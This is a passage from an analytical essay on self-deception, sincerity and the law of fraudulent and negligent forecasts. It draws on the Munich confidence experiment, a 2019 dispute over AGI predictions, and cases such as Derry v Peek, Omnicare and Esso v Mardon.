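Calling this self-deception suggests that it works like deceiving someone else. *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) starts from the usual account of deceiving others, in which deceivers don't believe what they convey and intend to deceive.

If deception requires disbelieving a claim and intending to mislead someone with it, self-deception is hard to explain. The forecaster would have to believe that the bridge has a 95% chance of opening and also that it has a 70% chance, while noticing the conflict. The forecaster would also have to carry out a plan to fool themselves, which should fail because they would know about it. Mele named the first problem the static paradox and the second the dynamic paradox.

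One way to explain self-deception is to divide the mind, so that one part knows the truth and another believes the falsehood. Krstić objects that the parts can't be separate enough for this to work. Deceivers set out to cause a belief because they think it false, so the two beliefs have to be connected.

Another solution is to spread the deception over time. The philosopher Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted to believe in God to act as if they already did. A forecaster could decide in January to read only the builder's optimistic press releases, and by April believe the 95%. Wehofsits accepts that such plans can work, and that the dynamic paradox is therefore not a real contradiction, but thinks such plans are unusual.

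Most philosophers now drop both conditions. In Wehofsits's version, people deceive themselves when a motive such as a wish or fear biases how they treat the evidence, and they end up believing something it doesn't support. They needn't be aware of the motive. A forecaster who misreads a schedule because of tiredness is therefore mistaken but not self-deceived. B, who relied on one rumor, may just be gullible. But if B wanted the bridge to open, and would have dismissed an equally flimsy rumor of a delay, B is self-deceived.

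Krstić objects that solutions like this reduce self-deception to a kind of error that involves no deception. Krstić would replace the intent requirement with one based on the function of the behavior. Wehofsits sees a different problem. Kant thought that people who deceive themselves go on to deceive others, and everyday experience seems to support this. But once D believes the 95%, D no longer meets the usual conditions for deceiving a client about it, so a would-be deceiver who succeeds in self-deception would only mislead others.

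### Whether people grow surer when persuasion pays

Many social scientists think people are overconfident because confidence feels good. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that overconfidence also helps them deceive others, and developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011. They hypothesized that people who believe their own exaggerations are more convincing because they have nothing to hide and show none of the signs of lying.

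To test this, researchers have to measure what people privately believe as well as what they say. Earlier experiments found that people state more confidence when they want to impress an audience or scare off a competitor, but those people may have been bluffing.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and compared their scores in anonymous groups of four. They told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face interviews that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half did not know about this yet. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two.

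The experimenters used a €3 prize to give participants a reason to answer honestly. Participants stated the chance of winning at which a lottery would be as attractive as a bet on being in the top two. The computer then picked a lottery at random. Participants got the lottery if its chance of winning was higher than the one they had stated, and the bet if it was lower. Anyone who exaggerated their chances risked getting the bet when the lottery was more likely to win.

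Participants who expected to persuade someone put their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the others. The average should have been 50%, so both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of the interviews raised the excess from about 8 percentage points to 12. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant without one person in the comparison group who answered 5%. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

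The interviews tested whether confidence persuades. Beforehand, each candidate saw a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two urns. The urn for candidates in the top two held 15 black balls out of 20, and the urn for the rest held only 5. A black ball suggested that a candidate was in the top two, but one ball in four was misleading, so luck made some candidates more confident than others who had done equally well. Each candidate then met four employers and told them only the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two. The employers earned money for judging accurately.

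Each extra point of a candidate's private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points when the researchers compared candidates who had stated the same number, so the employers were also responding to something in the candidates' manner. If confidence that comes from wanting to persuade works like confidence that comes from a lucky ball, the extra 4.2 points of confidence in the main experiment would have raised an employer's estimate by 1.3 points, a small advantage that could still decide a close contest.

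Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimate their performance more when their goal is to persuade others than when it is to be accurate, and that the added confidence makes them more persuasive. Participants could look for information about how they had done, and they searched in ways likely to bring good news.

These results support von Hippel and Trivers, but it is unclear how much their hypothesis explains. In the main Munich experiment, people who didn't expect to persuade anyone were about two-thirds as overconfident as the candidates. Some of this overconfidence may even have been rational. In their 2017 working paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele cite a proof by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra that people who reason correctly from their success at an easy task can, on average, rate themselves above average. This can't explain the difference between the groups,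 because both took the same test. Schwardmann and van der Weele also report that the difference was larger among people who thought confidence would help in the interviews, as one would expect if they wanted to persuade.

Sincerity may not be needed at all, since most people are poor at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, the employers had a three-minute lesson in lie detection. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, sincere confidence should have mattered more in those sessions. Taken at face value, the results went the other way, and the trained employers responded to the candidates' ability but not to their confidence. But by chance, very few candidates in those sessions had seen a ball of the wrong color, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from ability.

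The participants were also judging themselves, not a bridge. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite one experiment in which wanting to persuade others about an outside event distorted people's beliefs about it, so something similar could happen to D. But D's stated confidence is 25 points too high, far more than the 4 to 6 points the prospect of an interview added in the laboratory. Years of fees might have a larger effect, but nobody has shown this.

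### The "scam" dispute

In a 2019 dispute on an internet forum, Jessica Taylor argued that predictions of early artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks) were a "scam". The people making these predictions may have been in D's position. Taylor described an organization that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would speed up the technology. Taylor also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

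Taylor argued mainly that optimistic projects attract funding whether or not they deliver. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union put €1.3 billion into it. In the 1980s, a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers alarmed Americans, and some computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support. Taylor blamed predictions of early AGI on reasoning that people hide from themselves, and did not think most of the people making them were consciously lying.

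Several readers replied that the same could be said of forecasts that AGI would arrive late. Researchers who remembered earlier funding collapses had reason to avoid hype, and well-known figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were then saying that AGI was far away. A motive on one side doesn't show which way the forecasts lean overall.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to describing bias as lying or scamming. If he called Taylor a liar trying to scam readers, he wrote, and then explained that he meant only that Taylor was probably biased like everyone else, he would expect Taylor to be offended. In a later essay against what he called "lie inflation", he argued that if lying includes bias, nearly everyone is a liar, and the word is no longer very informative. People would apply it to their opponents and excuse the same failing in their friends.

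Zack Davis, who later wrote *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, agreed that the word "lie" has to exclude something. But he rejected the objection that a wide definition would make people angry, because their anger doesn't show whether the definition fits the facts. He also pointed out that a narrow definition is open to abuse, since liars like to describe their lies as lesser faults. Davis suspected that people who tell convenient falsehoods seldom consciously plan to deceive. If so, the ordinary definition of lying leaves out most of the behavior that worries us. Alexander answered that people invent definitions for a purpose and may choose them for their effects. English already has the word "bias" for what Taylor was describing.

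The word "scam" is more of a problem here than the underlying claim, because most readers take it to imply a plan. Money can distort forecasts without anyone running a fraud, and Taylor's evidence supports only the claim that money distorts them.

In the post *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, Hoffman (2017) argues that bad intent doesn't require a conscious plan. Hoffman describes a company that tests many versions of an advertisement, keeps whichever attracts the most customers, and never asks why it works. Perhaps nobody at the company decided to mislead, but the procedure doesn't favor true statements over false ones, so the company will end up using false ones whenever they sell better. Hoffman calls this bad intent because the company is disposed to say whatever pays, and outsiders can see that from its behavior without knowing what anyone there felt.

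Two readers objected to Hoffman's post in the comments on his own blog. One, a lawyer, said that courts care a great deal about what people knew and wanted, even though they usually have to infer it from conduct. The other called it a rhetorical trick to stretch a damning phrase to cover new cases, and said we still need words for the salesman who knows the customer doesn't need the product. Hoffman conceded that it would be better to distinguish degrees and kinds of bad faith.

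A disposition is at least testable. If D's confidence would drop once clients paid for accuracy, D is disposed to believe what sells. If it would stay at 95%, D has poor judgment. Another forum writer similarly proposed looking at how people respond to correction. Someone who mistakenly says that 57 is prime will usually thank you for pointing out that it is 3 × 19, while someone with a motive for the error will argue.

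AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than most people then expected, which counts in favor of the forecasters Taylor criticized. The executives' ten-year forecast runs until 2029 and the organization's twenty-year forecast until 2039, but both look far more reasonable now. Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that the people promoting AI had been "directionally correct". The part of Taylor's case that relied on doubting the technical arguments for early AGI now looks much weaker. Taylor had said that the post would have been very different, or wouldn't exist, if its author had found those arguments convincing.

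A forecaster who would have made the same prediction regardless of the evidence can still be right. Suppose early AGI had a 50% chance of happening. A careful expert would predict it in 80% of the cases where it was coming and 20% of the cases where it wasn't, while a fundraiser would predict it in every case. If you first thought the speaker was equally likely to be either, hearing the prediction should leave you 33% confident that it was the expert. Seeing the prediction come true should raise that only to 44%, because the fundraiser would have been right too.

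### Whether sincerity excuses D

We have to establish that D is sincere before asking whether that sincerity is an excuse. One reader of the dispute gave the example of someone who says "I'll be there in ten minutes" when it will take twenty. The reader counted this as a lie if the speaker would have said "twenty" at once to a friend who asked privately, with nothing at stake. It was not a lie if he would still have said "ten", even if the estimate came from wishful thinking.

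A private bet would be the same test for D. Suppose D can stake €90 to win €10 on each event that D calls 95% likely. D expects to gain €5 per bet and should accept, but given D's record, D would lose an average of €20. A, who privately thinks each event is 60% likely, would refuse.

If D takes the bet, there is a good case for leniency, because D is also a victim of the error and people can't choose their beliefs at will. The philosopher Neil Levy holds that people are not responsible for typical cases of self-deception. A participant in the forum dispute also pointed out that unconscious deception is hard to tell apart from an innocent mistake, so anyone who punishes it will also punish innocent people. Conscious liars can plan further ahead and hide the evidence, which is a reason to treat them more harshly.

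On the other side, Taylor warned that blaming only conscious deceivers rewards people who are good at forgetting inconvenient facts, because only they can then mislead others without blame. The Munich experiment strengthens this worry. Sincere confidence persuaded employers beyond the effect of the number a candidate stated, so D may be harder to see through than A. Davis added that motivated reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to incentives, including blame. Telling D that clients will hold the record against D may therefore improve D's forecasts, but the same threat would not improve C's, because C has no bias to correct.

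*Enemies vs Malefactors* (2023) recommends that communities pay less attention to intent and more to patterns of harm. This is sensible advice for a client deciding whether to hire D again, since the client needs protection whatever D's motives are. But a pattern of harm doesn't show that D deserves blame, because it can also come from incompetence.

The better case for blaming D concerns how D handled the evidence. Wehofsits argues that people can often control parts of the process that leads to self-deception, even if they can't control how it begins. D can't decide to feel 70% sure, but can decide to write down each forecast and check it later. If D has had no results to check because the bridges take decades to finish, D has a good excuse. But if D has seen six bridges open late and found a special reason to disregard each one, D is to blame for disregarding them, despite having told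 no lies. A related legal notion, recklessness, applies to people who disregard a risk they know about.

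## Fraud: the state of mind the law requires for a prediction

People who lose money by trusting a false statement often sue whoever made it, so courts have had to decide how far sincerity protects a speaker like D. In English and American law, the victim can sue for deceit, also called fraud, which is a tort (a wrong for which the victim can claim damages). A claim for deceit generally requires the speaker to have had a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter, unlike a claim for negligence or most claims under consumer law.

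### Honest belief as a defense

The leading English case concerned a tramway company in Plymouth. An Act of Parliament allowed the company to use horses, or steam power if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. In 1883 the directors issued a prospectus that said the company had "the right to use steam" but did not mention the need for consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then consented to steam on only certain parts of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors.

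The directors testified that they thought the consent was a formality. One of them, a barrister named Wilde, said the Board had seen plans mentioning steam and had not objected. The trial judge believed them, but the Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889).

Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He regarded recklessness as a case of not believing the statement, since people who don't care whether a statement is true have no real belief in it. An honest belief is therefore a complete defense, however weak the reasons for it. Motive is irrelevant, so someone who knowingly makes a false statement can commit fraud without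 wanting to cheat or injure anyone.

"Careless" can mean failing to take care that a statement is true or not caring whether it is false. The directors' lawyers drew this distinction, and only the second is fraud. B was careless in relying on one rumor, but he did care about the truth. Michael convinced Gertrude that a bridge was safe when he had no idea whether it was, and he didn't care whether he was right. By Herschell's test he committed fraud if he meant her to act on what he said and she suffered a loss by doing so.

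Weak grounds still matter as evidence of whether the speaker held the belief. Herschell thought some beliefs are so baseless that a court should conclude the speaker never held them. To decide whether the directors were telling the truth, he asked whether a reasonable person in their position might have believed the same thing. He noted that a general who reported to the Board of Trade, and obviously knew the terms of the Act, had made the same mistake. Herschell also said that people who shut their eyes to the facts, or purposely avoid asking about them, have no honest belief and are as fraudulent as liars.

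He reached this result somewhat reluctantly. He saw a good case for making directors pay for careless statements in a prospectus, but thought Parliament should create that liability, rather than judges stretching the word "fraud" to cover it. Every director except Wilde had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, and Lord Bramwell, another of the judges, worried that directors who were safe from loss might have been less careful about the truth. He cleared them anyway because a convenient belief can still be honest, and the same rule protects D.

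### Wanting someone to rely on the statement

Scienter concerns what speakers think of their own statements. Deceit traditionally also requires that they intend somebody to rely on those statements. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Bowen of the Court of Appeal held that the purpose of a lie doesn't matter, but that the liar must intend the hearer to rely on it. Massachusetts's model jury instructions, *Misrepresentation* (2021), similarly require proof that the defendant intended the plaintiff to rely on the statement, but not proof of intent to deceive.

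The intent to cause a false belief and the intent to induce reliance usually go together, because someone who knows a statement is false and wants a client to act on it must want the client to believe it, or at least take it seriously. A speaker who doesn't know whether the statement is true can have only the second intent. For example, a forecaster may have no idea whether 95% is right but want the client to sign a lease because of it. That forecaster intends reliance but isn't aiming to cause a false belief, because he or she would be just as pleased if the number turned out to be sound.

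*A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (Gergen 2018) describes a case about a spiritualist's predictions. In 1937 the Reverend Lillian Lee told Albert Hyma, a history professor at the University of Michigan, to keep his stock in a failing paint company because God had told her the company would come into great wealth. Ten years later, she told him the spirits had said there was oil under his land. The company failed and the well was dry. When Hyma sued, Lee argued that she had gained nothing from misleading him. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 1953 that this was no defense if she had meant him to act on her statements. The law of deceit therefore doesn't require the sender to benefit, whereas Skyrms does.

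English law still requires the speaker to have intended the kind of action that caused the loss. American law has mostly relaxed this requirement. Under section 531 of the 1977 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the speaker need only have had reason to expect the hearer's reliance. Gergen gives the example of an Oregon well driller's sons who lined a well to a depth of eight and a half feet instead of eighteen and falsified the official record. They didn't care whether anyone who later bought the land would read it. Under the English rule, the buyers could not have sued them for deceit, but the Oregon Supreme Court let the claim go ahead.

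The contrast is less sharp in practice. Foxton (2025), a judge of London's Commercial Court, points out in the lecture *Careless Whispers and (Sweet) Little Lies* that many English cases blur the difference between intending that someone will rely on a statement and merely foreseeing it. Philosophers who argue about oblique intention also have difficulty separating the two.

### Confidence and basis

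*Derry v Peek* works best for statements that a speaker either believes or doesn't. Section 526 of the *Restatement* fits forecasts better, because it also covers how sure speakers are and what evidence they have. As Gergen summarizes it, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker

- knows or believes that the matter is not as represented,
- knows that he or she lacks the confidence that the statement expresses or implies, or
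- knows that he or she lacks the basis that the statement expresses or implies.

A forecaster who announces that the bridge will open, but thinks it will probably stay shut, believes that the matter is not as represented. This is an ordinary lie, and the forecaster clearly has the state of mind that Herschell required for fraud.

The rule about confidence covers exaggeration. Suppose A, whose credence is 0.6, says flatly that the bridge will open. By Marsili's condition this isn't a lie, and A arguably even honestly believes it. But a flat statement implies much more confidence than 60%, and if A knows that, the misrepresentation is fraudulent under section 526. The section sets no minimum gap between the confidence expressed and the confidence felt. Someone who said "95%" while thinking 94% would normally be excused, though, because a separate rule requires the false statement to be important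 to the decision.

Gergen applies similar reasoning to Harold Camping, a broadcaster who prophesied that the saved would rise to heaven on May 21, 2011. Some followers quit their jobs. Gergen argues that a jury could have found Camping reckless even if he believed the prophecy, as long as he knew of a sufficient risk that the event would come later and still called the date certain. Apparently nobody sued, and Gergen thinks a claim would have failed for other reasons. In England, Camping would not have been liable because he didn't make the prophecy to get people to quit their jobs. In the United States, a court would have held that his followers were not justified in relying on such a widely ridiculed prophecy.

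Under the rule about basis, someone who fully believes a forecast can still commit fraud. If B says "My research puts it at 95%" and has done no research, B is lying about the evidence, like Carson's speaker on the solemn occasion. The case is harder if B says only "95%". Clients might assume that such a precise figure comes from a calculation, or at least from a conversation with the builder. But Gergen stresses that every part of section 526 requires speakers to be aware of how they are misleading others. B must know both that the evidence is a rumor and that the forecast implies something better. If B thinks a rumor is all that anyone expects, B has not committed fraud.

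California law comes closer to making unsupported confidence fraudulent in itself. Section 1572 of the state's Civil Code, as reproduced by the law firm Stimmel Law, lists several kinds of "actual fraud" between parties to a contract. Subsection 2 covers a positive assertion of something untrue, "in a manner not warranted by the information of the person making it", even if that person believes it. The speaker must still intend either to deceive the other party or to induce that party to enter the contract. Most sellers have the second intention, and someone can easily have it while honestly believing the assertion.

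Read literally, this subsection treats as fraud the conduct that Herschell refused to call fraud. To sell shares, the directors of the tramway company made a positive assertion that their information didn't warrant. The disagreement is partly about labels, because a legislature can call whatever conduct it wants to discourage "fraud". California's code also counts assertions made without reasonable grounds as a form of "deceit", though lawyers call them negligent misrepresentation. The statute shows that a legal rule against unsupported confidence is possible, but not that a sincere speaker deceives anyone in the ordinary sense.

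### When a prediction misstates a fact

All these rules require a false statement, usually one of fact. A prediction about the bridge isn't a fact that anyone can check when the forecaster makes it. Under the Massachusetts instructions, a statement about a future event usually doesn't count as a statement of fact unless the speaker knew more about it than the hearer did. Stimmel Law gives a similar rule for California, with an exception for people who present themselves as specially qualified. A professional forecaster therefore has less protection than an amateur.

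A prediction can also misstate a present fact, such as the speaker's state of mind. In *Edgington*, a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to finish buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish. They really needed it to pay pressing debts. Their lawyers argued that they had only stated an intention. Bowen replied that what a man has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though harder to prove. The directors seem to have been optimistic about the company, since they had lent it their own money, but that didn't help them because the false statement was about how they planned to use the loan.

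If an intention is a fact, so is a degree of confidence. A's "95%" misstated A's own opinion, so the forecast was false in that respect when A made it, whether or not the bridge later opened. The Massachusetts instructions apply the same reasoning to a seller who calls a used car reliable without believing it.

Courts face this issue more often with broken promises than with forecasts. American courts hold that people who promise something imply that they intend to do it, so making a promise without that intention can be promissory fraud. In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, Ayres and Klass (2006) argue that the intention matters to the other party only because it makes performance more likely. They propose that courts should read a promise as also implying at least a 50% chance of performance, unless the evidence suggests otherwise.

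Suppose a builder sincerely intends to finish the bridge by June but knows the chance of doing so is only 30%. The builder has not misstated the intention but, under the proposal, has knowingly misrepresented the chance of success. If the builder honestly but wrongly thought the chance was 80%, the implied claim would be just as false, but it would not be fraudulent, because Ayres and Klass keep the requirement of scienter. They would also let the parties show that a promise implied some other figure, so a builder who promised "a 95% chance" would be held to 95%.

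The claim is judged as of the day of the promise, regardless of what happens later. This avoids punishing a builder for bad luck, but it requires a jury to estimate how likely a single event was. The 50% threshold makes this easier, since jurors need only decide whether success was more likely than failure. Deciding whether a bridge had a 95% or an 85% chance of opening would be much harder.

A forecast may also misstate the facts that support it. An auctioneer's description of a hotel called Frederick Fleck, who leased it, "a most desirable tenant". According to isurv's summary of the 1884 case *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation*, Fleck had paid one quarter's rent in small amounts under pressure and had not paid the next. He later went into liquidation. The court held that the description was more than an opinion, because it implied that nothing had happened to suggest Fleck was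 undesirable. Bowen, who also sat in this case, reasoned that someone who knows the facts much better than the other side implies, by stating an opinion, that he knows facts that justify it.

The same principle would apply if inspectors had just failed a bridge and its owner told a prospective tenant that it would "very probably" open in June. The tenant can't see the inspectors' report and would assume that nothing in it contradicts the forecast. If both had read the report, the owner's opinion would imply much less.

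### Forecasts to investors

American securities law has the most detailed rules on predictions, and some of them don't require fraud. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares sue without proving intent to deceive if the registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, was false or misleading. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

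The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion doesn't become untrue by proving wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor has just introduced a better one. Her statement is false, but it would have been true if she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, because she did believe it. Even with "I believe", she would have misstated a fact if she had known that her televisions were second best, or if she had wrongly added that they used a patented technology.

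An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. The Court held that investors may reasonably infer from an opinion what the company knew or how it looked into the matter. A company that says it believes a bridge will open by June, without having asked the builder, may therefore mislead them. A company needn't disclose every fact that points the other way, because reasonable investors don't expect all the evidence to agree. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that one contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability. The Court returned the case to the lower courts to decide whether the funds had identified an omission that made the opinions misleading in context.

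Investors who sue for fraud usually rely on a different provision, Rule 10b-5, which does require scienter. Under the usual test, described in the Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), the defendant must have known that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded a substantial risk that it was.

Congress made such suits harder to win in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which gives many forecasts by publicly traded companies a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits. A company can qualify by identifying the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. Even without adequate warnings, the company is liable only if investors prove actual knowledge, not just recklessness, that the forecast was false or misleading.

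The Act reverses part of Herschell's test for the forecasts it covers. An executive who announces a 95% chance without caring whether the figure is right has no honest belief in it, but may escape liability because he doesn't know that it is wrong. The Act's two protections are also alternatives, so good enough warnings can protect a company even if its executives don't believe the forecast. This makes some sense, because investors who know what could go wrong are less likely to be misled, but a list of risks such as strikes and bad weather wouldn't tell them that the person forecasting 95% privately thinks 60%.

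Companies can't protect a false claim about the present by attaching it to a prediction. Tellabs made equipment for fiber-optic networks. In early 2001 it told investors that its main product, a switching system, was "still going strong". According to the investors' complaint, Tellabs's largest customer had just halved its orders, and the company was shipping customers millions of dollars' worth of systems they hadn't requested. Judge Richard Posner explained that "still going strong" meant both that sales were strong and that they would remain so for a while. The safe harbor for predictions did not cover the claim about current sales. He added that a statement in the present tense can still be a prediction, as in "Our earnings are certain to double".

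A company might therefore be protected if it said "There is a 95% chance that the bridge will open by June", but not if it said "Work is on schedule, so there is a 95% chance" when work was a month behind. The added reason would make the forecast more persuasive and easier to disprove.

Posner also considered whose state of mind counts when a company makes a statement. Suppose a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and the chief executive repeats the figure in good faith. The clerk made a mistake and the executive was at worst careless, so nobody committed fraud, and a court can't combine their two states of mind into a guilty one. But investors don't always have to identify the guilty person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, a court could infer that some official who approved the announcement knew it was false.

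### Whether the tort of deceit is about deception

In *Deceit Is Not Deception (And Other Truths)*, Cox, a legal philosopher at Fordham University, argues that it is a mistake to treat these rules as the law's theory of deception. Cox claims that the tort of deceit has always been about manipulation, and that deception is only one way to commit it. On this view, the wrong lies in how a speaker gets someone to act. Cox argues that this explains several puzzles, including why a false statement must be important to the hearer's decision, why omissions can be fraudulent, and why people have been able to sue over statements that the speaker believed.

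An English case, *Zurich v Hayward* (2016), supports Cox's view. A man exaggerated his injuries from an accident at work. The insurer suspected this but settled the claim because it feared a court would believe him. When better evidence emerged, the UK Supreme Court held that the insurer could undo the settlement, even though the insurer had never fully believed his story. Foxton concludes that people who sue for deceit no longer have to show that they believed the false statement. The man's lie got the insurer to pay without convincing it, so his conduct is easier to describe as manipulation than as successful deception.

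Foxton is uneasy about this development because, if victims can sue over a lie they didn't believe, it is hard to say why deceit shouldn't cover any loss that dishonesty causes. He imagines a claimant who gets an insurer to settle by threatening to spread lies about it, and doubts that this would be deceit. In a 2024 case, he refused to let a bank claim for deceit over the cost of fighting a lawsuit based on documents the bank knew were forged. His worry also applies to Cox's theory, because threats and flattery can manipulate people too. A theory of the tort has to explain why it normally requires a false statement, and deception explains this more easily than manipulation does.

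The law of deceit can't settle what deception is, because courts use it to decide who should pay for a loss. A good rule for that purpose may hold some people liable who deceived nobody and excuse others who did.

### Verdicts on A to D

Suppose each forecaster wanted the client to lease property near the bridge, and the client reasonably relied on the 95% and lost money.

| Forecaster | *Derry v Peek* | Section 526 | California's section 1572 |
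|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | Fraud | Fraud, because A did not believe the figure |
| B | Not fraud | Fraud only if B knew that the forecast implied better evidence | Possibly fraud under subsection 2 |
| C | Not fraud | Not fraud | Not fraud |
| D | Not fraud, unless D deliberately avoided the facts | Fraud only if D knew that the forecast implied a better record | Possibly fraud under subsection 2, if the record shows that D's information didn't warrant the figure |

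A's motive, so important to the philosophers, hardly matters in fraud law. A commits fraud whether selling land or obeying an employer, as long as A meant the client to rely on the number. The client who discounts A's forecasts and settles on 60% has a much weaker claim, because A's exaggeration didn't cause the loss. If A spoke for a publicly traded company that owned the bridge, investors could use an email giving the lower figure to prove actual knowledge, but they might still lose if the company had published adequate warnings.

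B's position varies most from one rule to another. Under *Derry v Peek*, the rumor is evidence that B may not have believed the 95%, but B is not liable if the court accepts that B did. In California, B's sincerity would not be enough under subsection 2, but B could argue that a 95% forecast is an opinion and not a "positive assertion" of something untrue. That argument would be weaker if clients paid B for professional expertise.

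D has the same defense as the tramway directors, that the belief was honest even though it was profitable. To defeat it, a client would have to show that D suspected the record was bad and avoided looking. Under the stricter Massachusetts instructions, a speaker who believed a statement is still reckless if they could easily have discovered the truth. But D has made no explicit claim about the record, and speakers usually have no duty to volunteer information. The client's case would be much stronger if D had boasted about the bridges that opened on time and left out the ones that didn't, because a half-truth can count as a false statement and D could have checked the claim in an afternoon.

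## Negligent and misleading forecasts: liability without intent

B believed the rumor about the bridge, so B's client would probably lose a lawsuit for fraud. The client might still win under other rules, because in many countries a forecaster can be liable for unknowingly giving a client a false impression. Some of the laws that impose this liability use the word "deceptive".

Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, argues that philosophers should follow lawyers here. Shiffrin thinks they have concentrated on deception as a kind of wrongful manipulation and neglected deception that results from negligence.

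### Responsibility for what others believe

Shiffrin suggests that negligent deception can be wrong even when deliberate deception about the same thing would be permissible. Suppose a friend tells you he is busy on Saturday. If he says so to keep your surprise party secret, few people would object. But if he is free and didn't check his calendar, and you pay for a taxi to the hospital because you think he can't drive you, you have a complaint.

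Anyone who accepts that deception can be negligent has to distinguish negligent deception from ordinary mistakes and misunderstandings. Someone who gets a film's release date wrong in casual conversation has also caused a false belief by not checking. For Shiffrin, the distinction depends on how people rely on each other for knowledge, and on when that makes one person responsible for what another believes. A doctor knows that a patient can't repeat the tests, whereas a film fan can look up the date and doesn't expect a friend to have done so first.

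A dispute in medical ethics concerns the same problem. Doug Hardman, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, defined deception in medicine as introducing or sustaining a patient's false belief about their condition or treatment. He described an acupuncturist who sincerely tells a patient that disrupted "vital energy" is causing his back pain, based on research that isn't credible by the standards of modern medicine. Hardman suggested she might be deceiving the patient unintentionally.

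Colgrove (2022), in *Deception, intention and clinical practice*, replied that Hardman's definition of deception has absurd results. For example, a diabetic patient might think that being told to monitor his blood sugar would prove that all doctors work for the drug companies. If his doctor correctly gives him that advice, she sustains his false belief and, by Hardman's definition, deceives him. Colgrove concludes that deception requires intent.

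Read strictly, Hardman's definition may not cover the patient's belief, which is about doctors in general and not about his condition or treatment. But Colgrove could easily change the example so that the patient thinks the monitoring itself is a fraud. More seriously, the example shows only that Hardman's definition needs another condition. Requiring intent would exclude the doctor, but other conditions might too.

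Hardman (2023), in *Unintentional deception still deceives*, accepts that the definition was too broad and proposes adding a requirement of responsibility rather than intent. This seems to give the right result for the diabetic patient, since a doctor who gives sound advice isn't responsible for a conspiracy theory that the patient attaches to it. The acupuncturist is more plausibly responsible, because she offers treatment as an expert and could have found out how weak the research was.

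Gregory Klass, the law professor who proposed the 50% rule for promises with Ian Ayres, has suggested something similar. In a discussion recorded in *Deception Roundtable* (2016), he offered a very general definition of deception as "an act or omission that wrongfully causes a false belief in another". He added that lawyers would still have to work out which duties and kinds of causation matter.

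Critics can reply that Hardman and Klass are describing a wrong other than deception. Colgrove distinguishes deceiving patients from misleading them by accident, as doctors may do, and notes that people can handle the truth badly in many ways. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics just to get home on time, without caring what the patient believes, is at fault even if he doesn't deceive her. Carelessness about evidence could be another such fault, which English already calls "negligence".

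Klass's definition also makes it harder to explain why deception is wrong. We often blame people *because* they deceived someone. If "deceived" already means "wrongfully caused a false belief", that explanation is circular. The definition also excludes justified deception, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Hardman can avoid this problem if "responsible" means only that someone has to answer for the belief. The person who lies is then responsible for the murderer's false belief, but can justify causing it.

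Even so, responsibility seems too broad a test for deception. A railway clerk who forgets to update the departures board is responsible for what the passengers believe about their trains. Most people would say he misled them, but "deceived" suggests he meant to. Shiffrin's complaint about philosophers doesn't depend on the word "deceived", though. The passengers have been wronged, and an account that considers only intentional deception can't explain how.

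### A forecast of petrol sales

In *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976), the English Court of Appeal had to decide when a forecaster is responsible for a client's belief. In 1961 Esso found a site for a petrol station on one of the busiest streets in Southport. Its staff estimated that the station would sell 200,000 gallons a year once established, and Esso bought the site because of that figure.

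The local planning authority then insisted that Esso build the station back to front, with the showroom facing the main street and the pumps behind it, where passing drivers couldn't see them. Esso complied but did not revise its estimate. The trial judge called this a "fatal error" and found that it was due to a lack of care.

In 1963 two Esso managers interviewed Philip Mardon as a possible tenant and told him that the station would sell 200,000 gallons in its third year. Mardon thought 100,000 to 150,000 was more realistic, but he accepted their estimate because one of the managers, Mr. Leitch, had 40 years' experience in the trade. He then signed a three-year lease at a rent of £2,500 a year, rising to £3,000.

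The station sold 58,375 gallons in the first year, 83,306 in the second and 86,502 in the third, which was 43% of the forecast. Mardon's own guess had also been too high, but Esso's forecast roughly tripled his error about the third year, from about 38,000 gallons (measured from the middle of his range) to 113,000. Esso acknowledged that he had been an extremely good tenant, but he lost £6,270 of capital and ran up an overdraft of £7,774. When Esso sued him for the site and unpaid petrol bills, he counterclaimed over the forecast.

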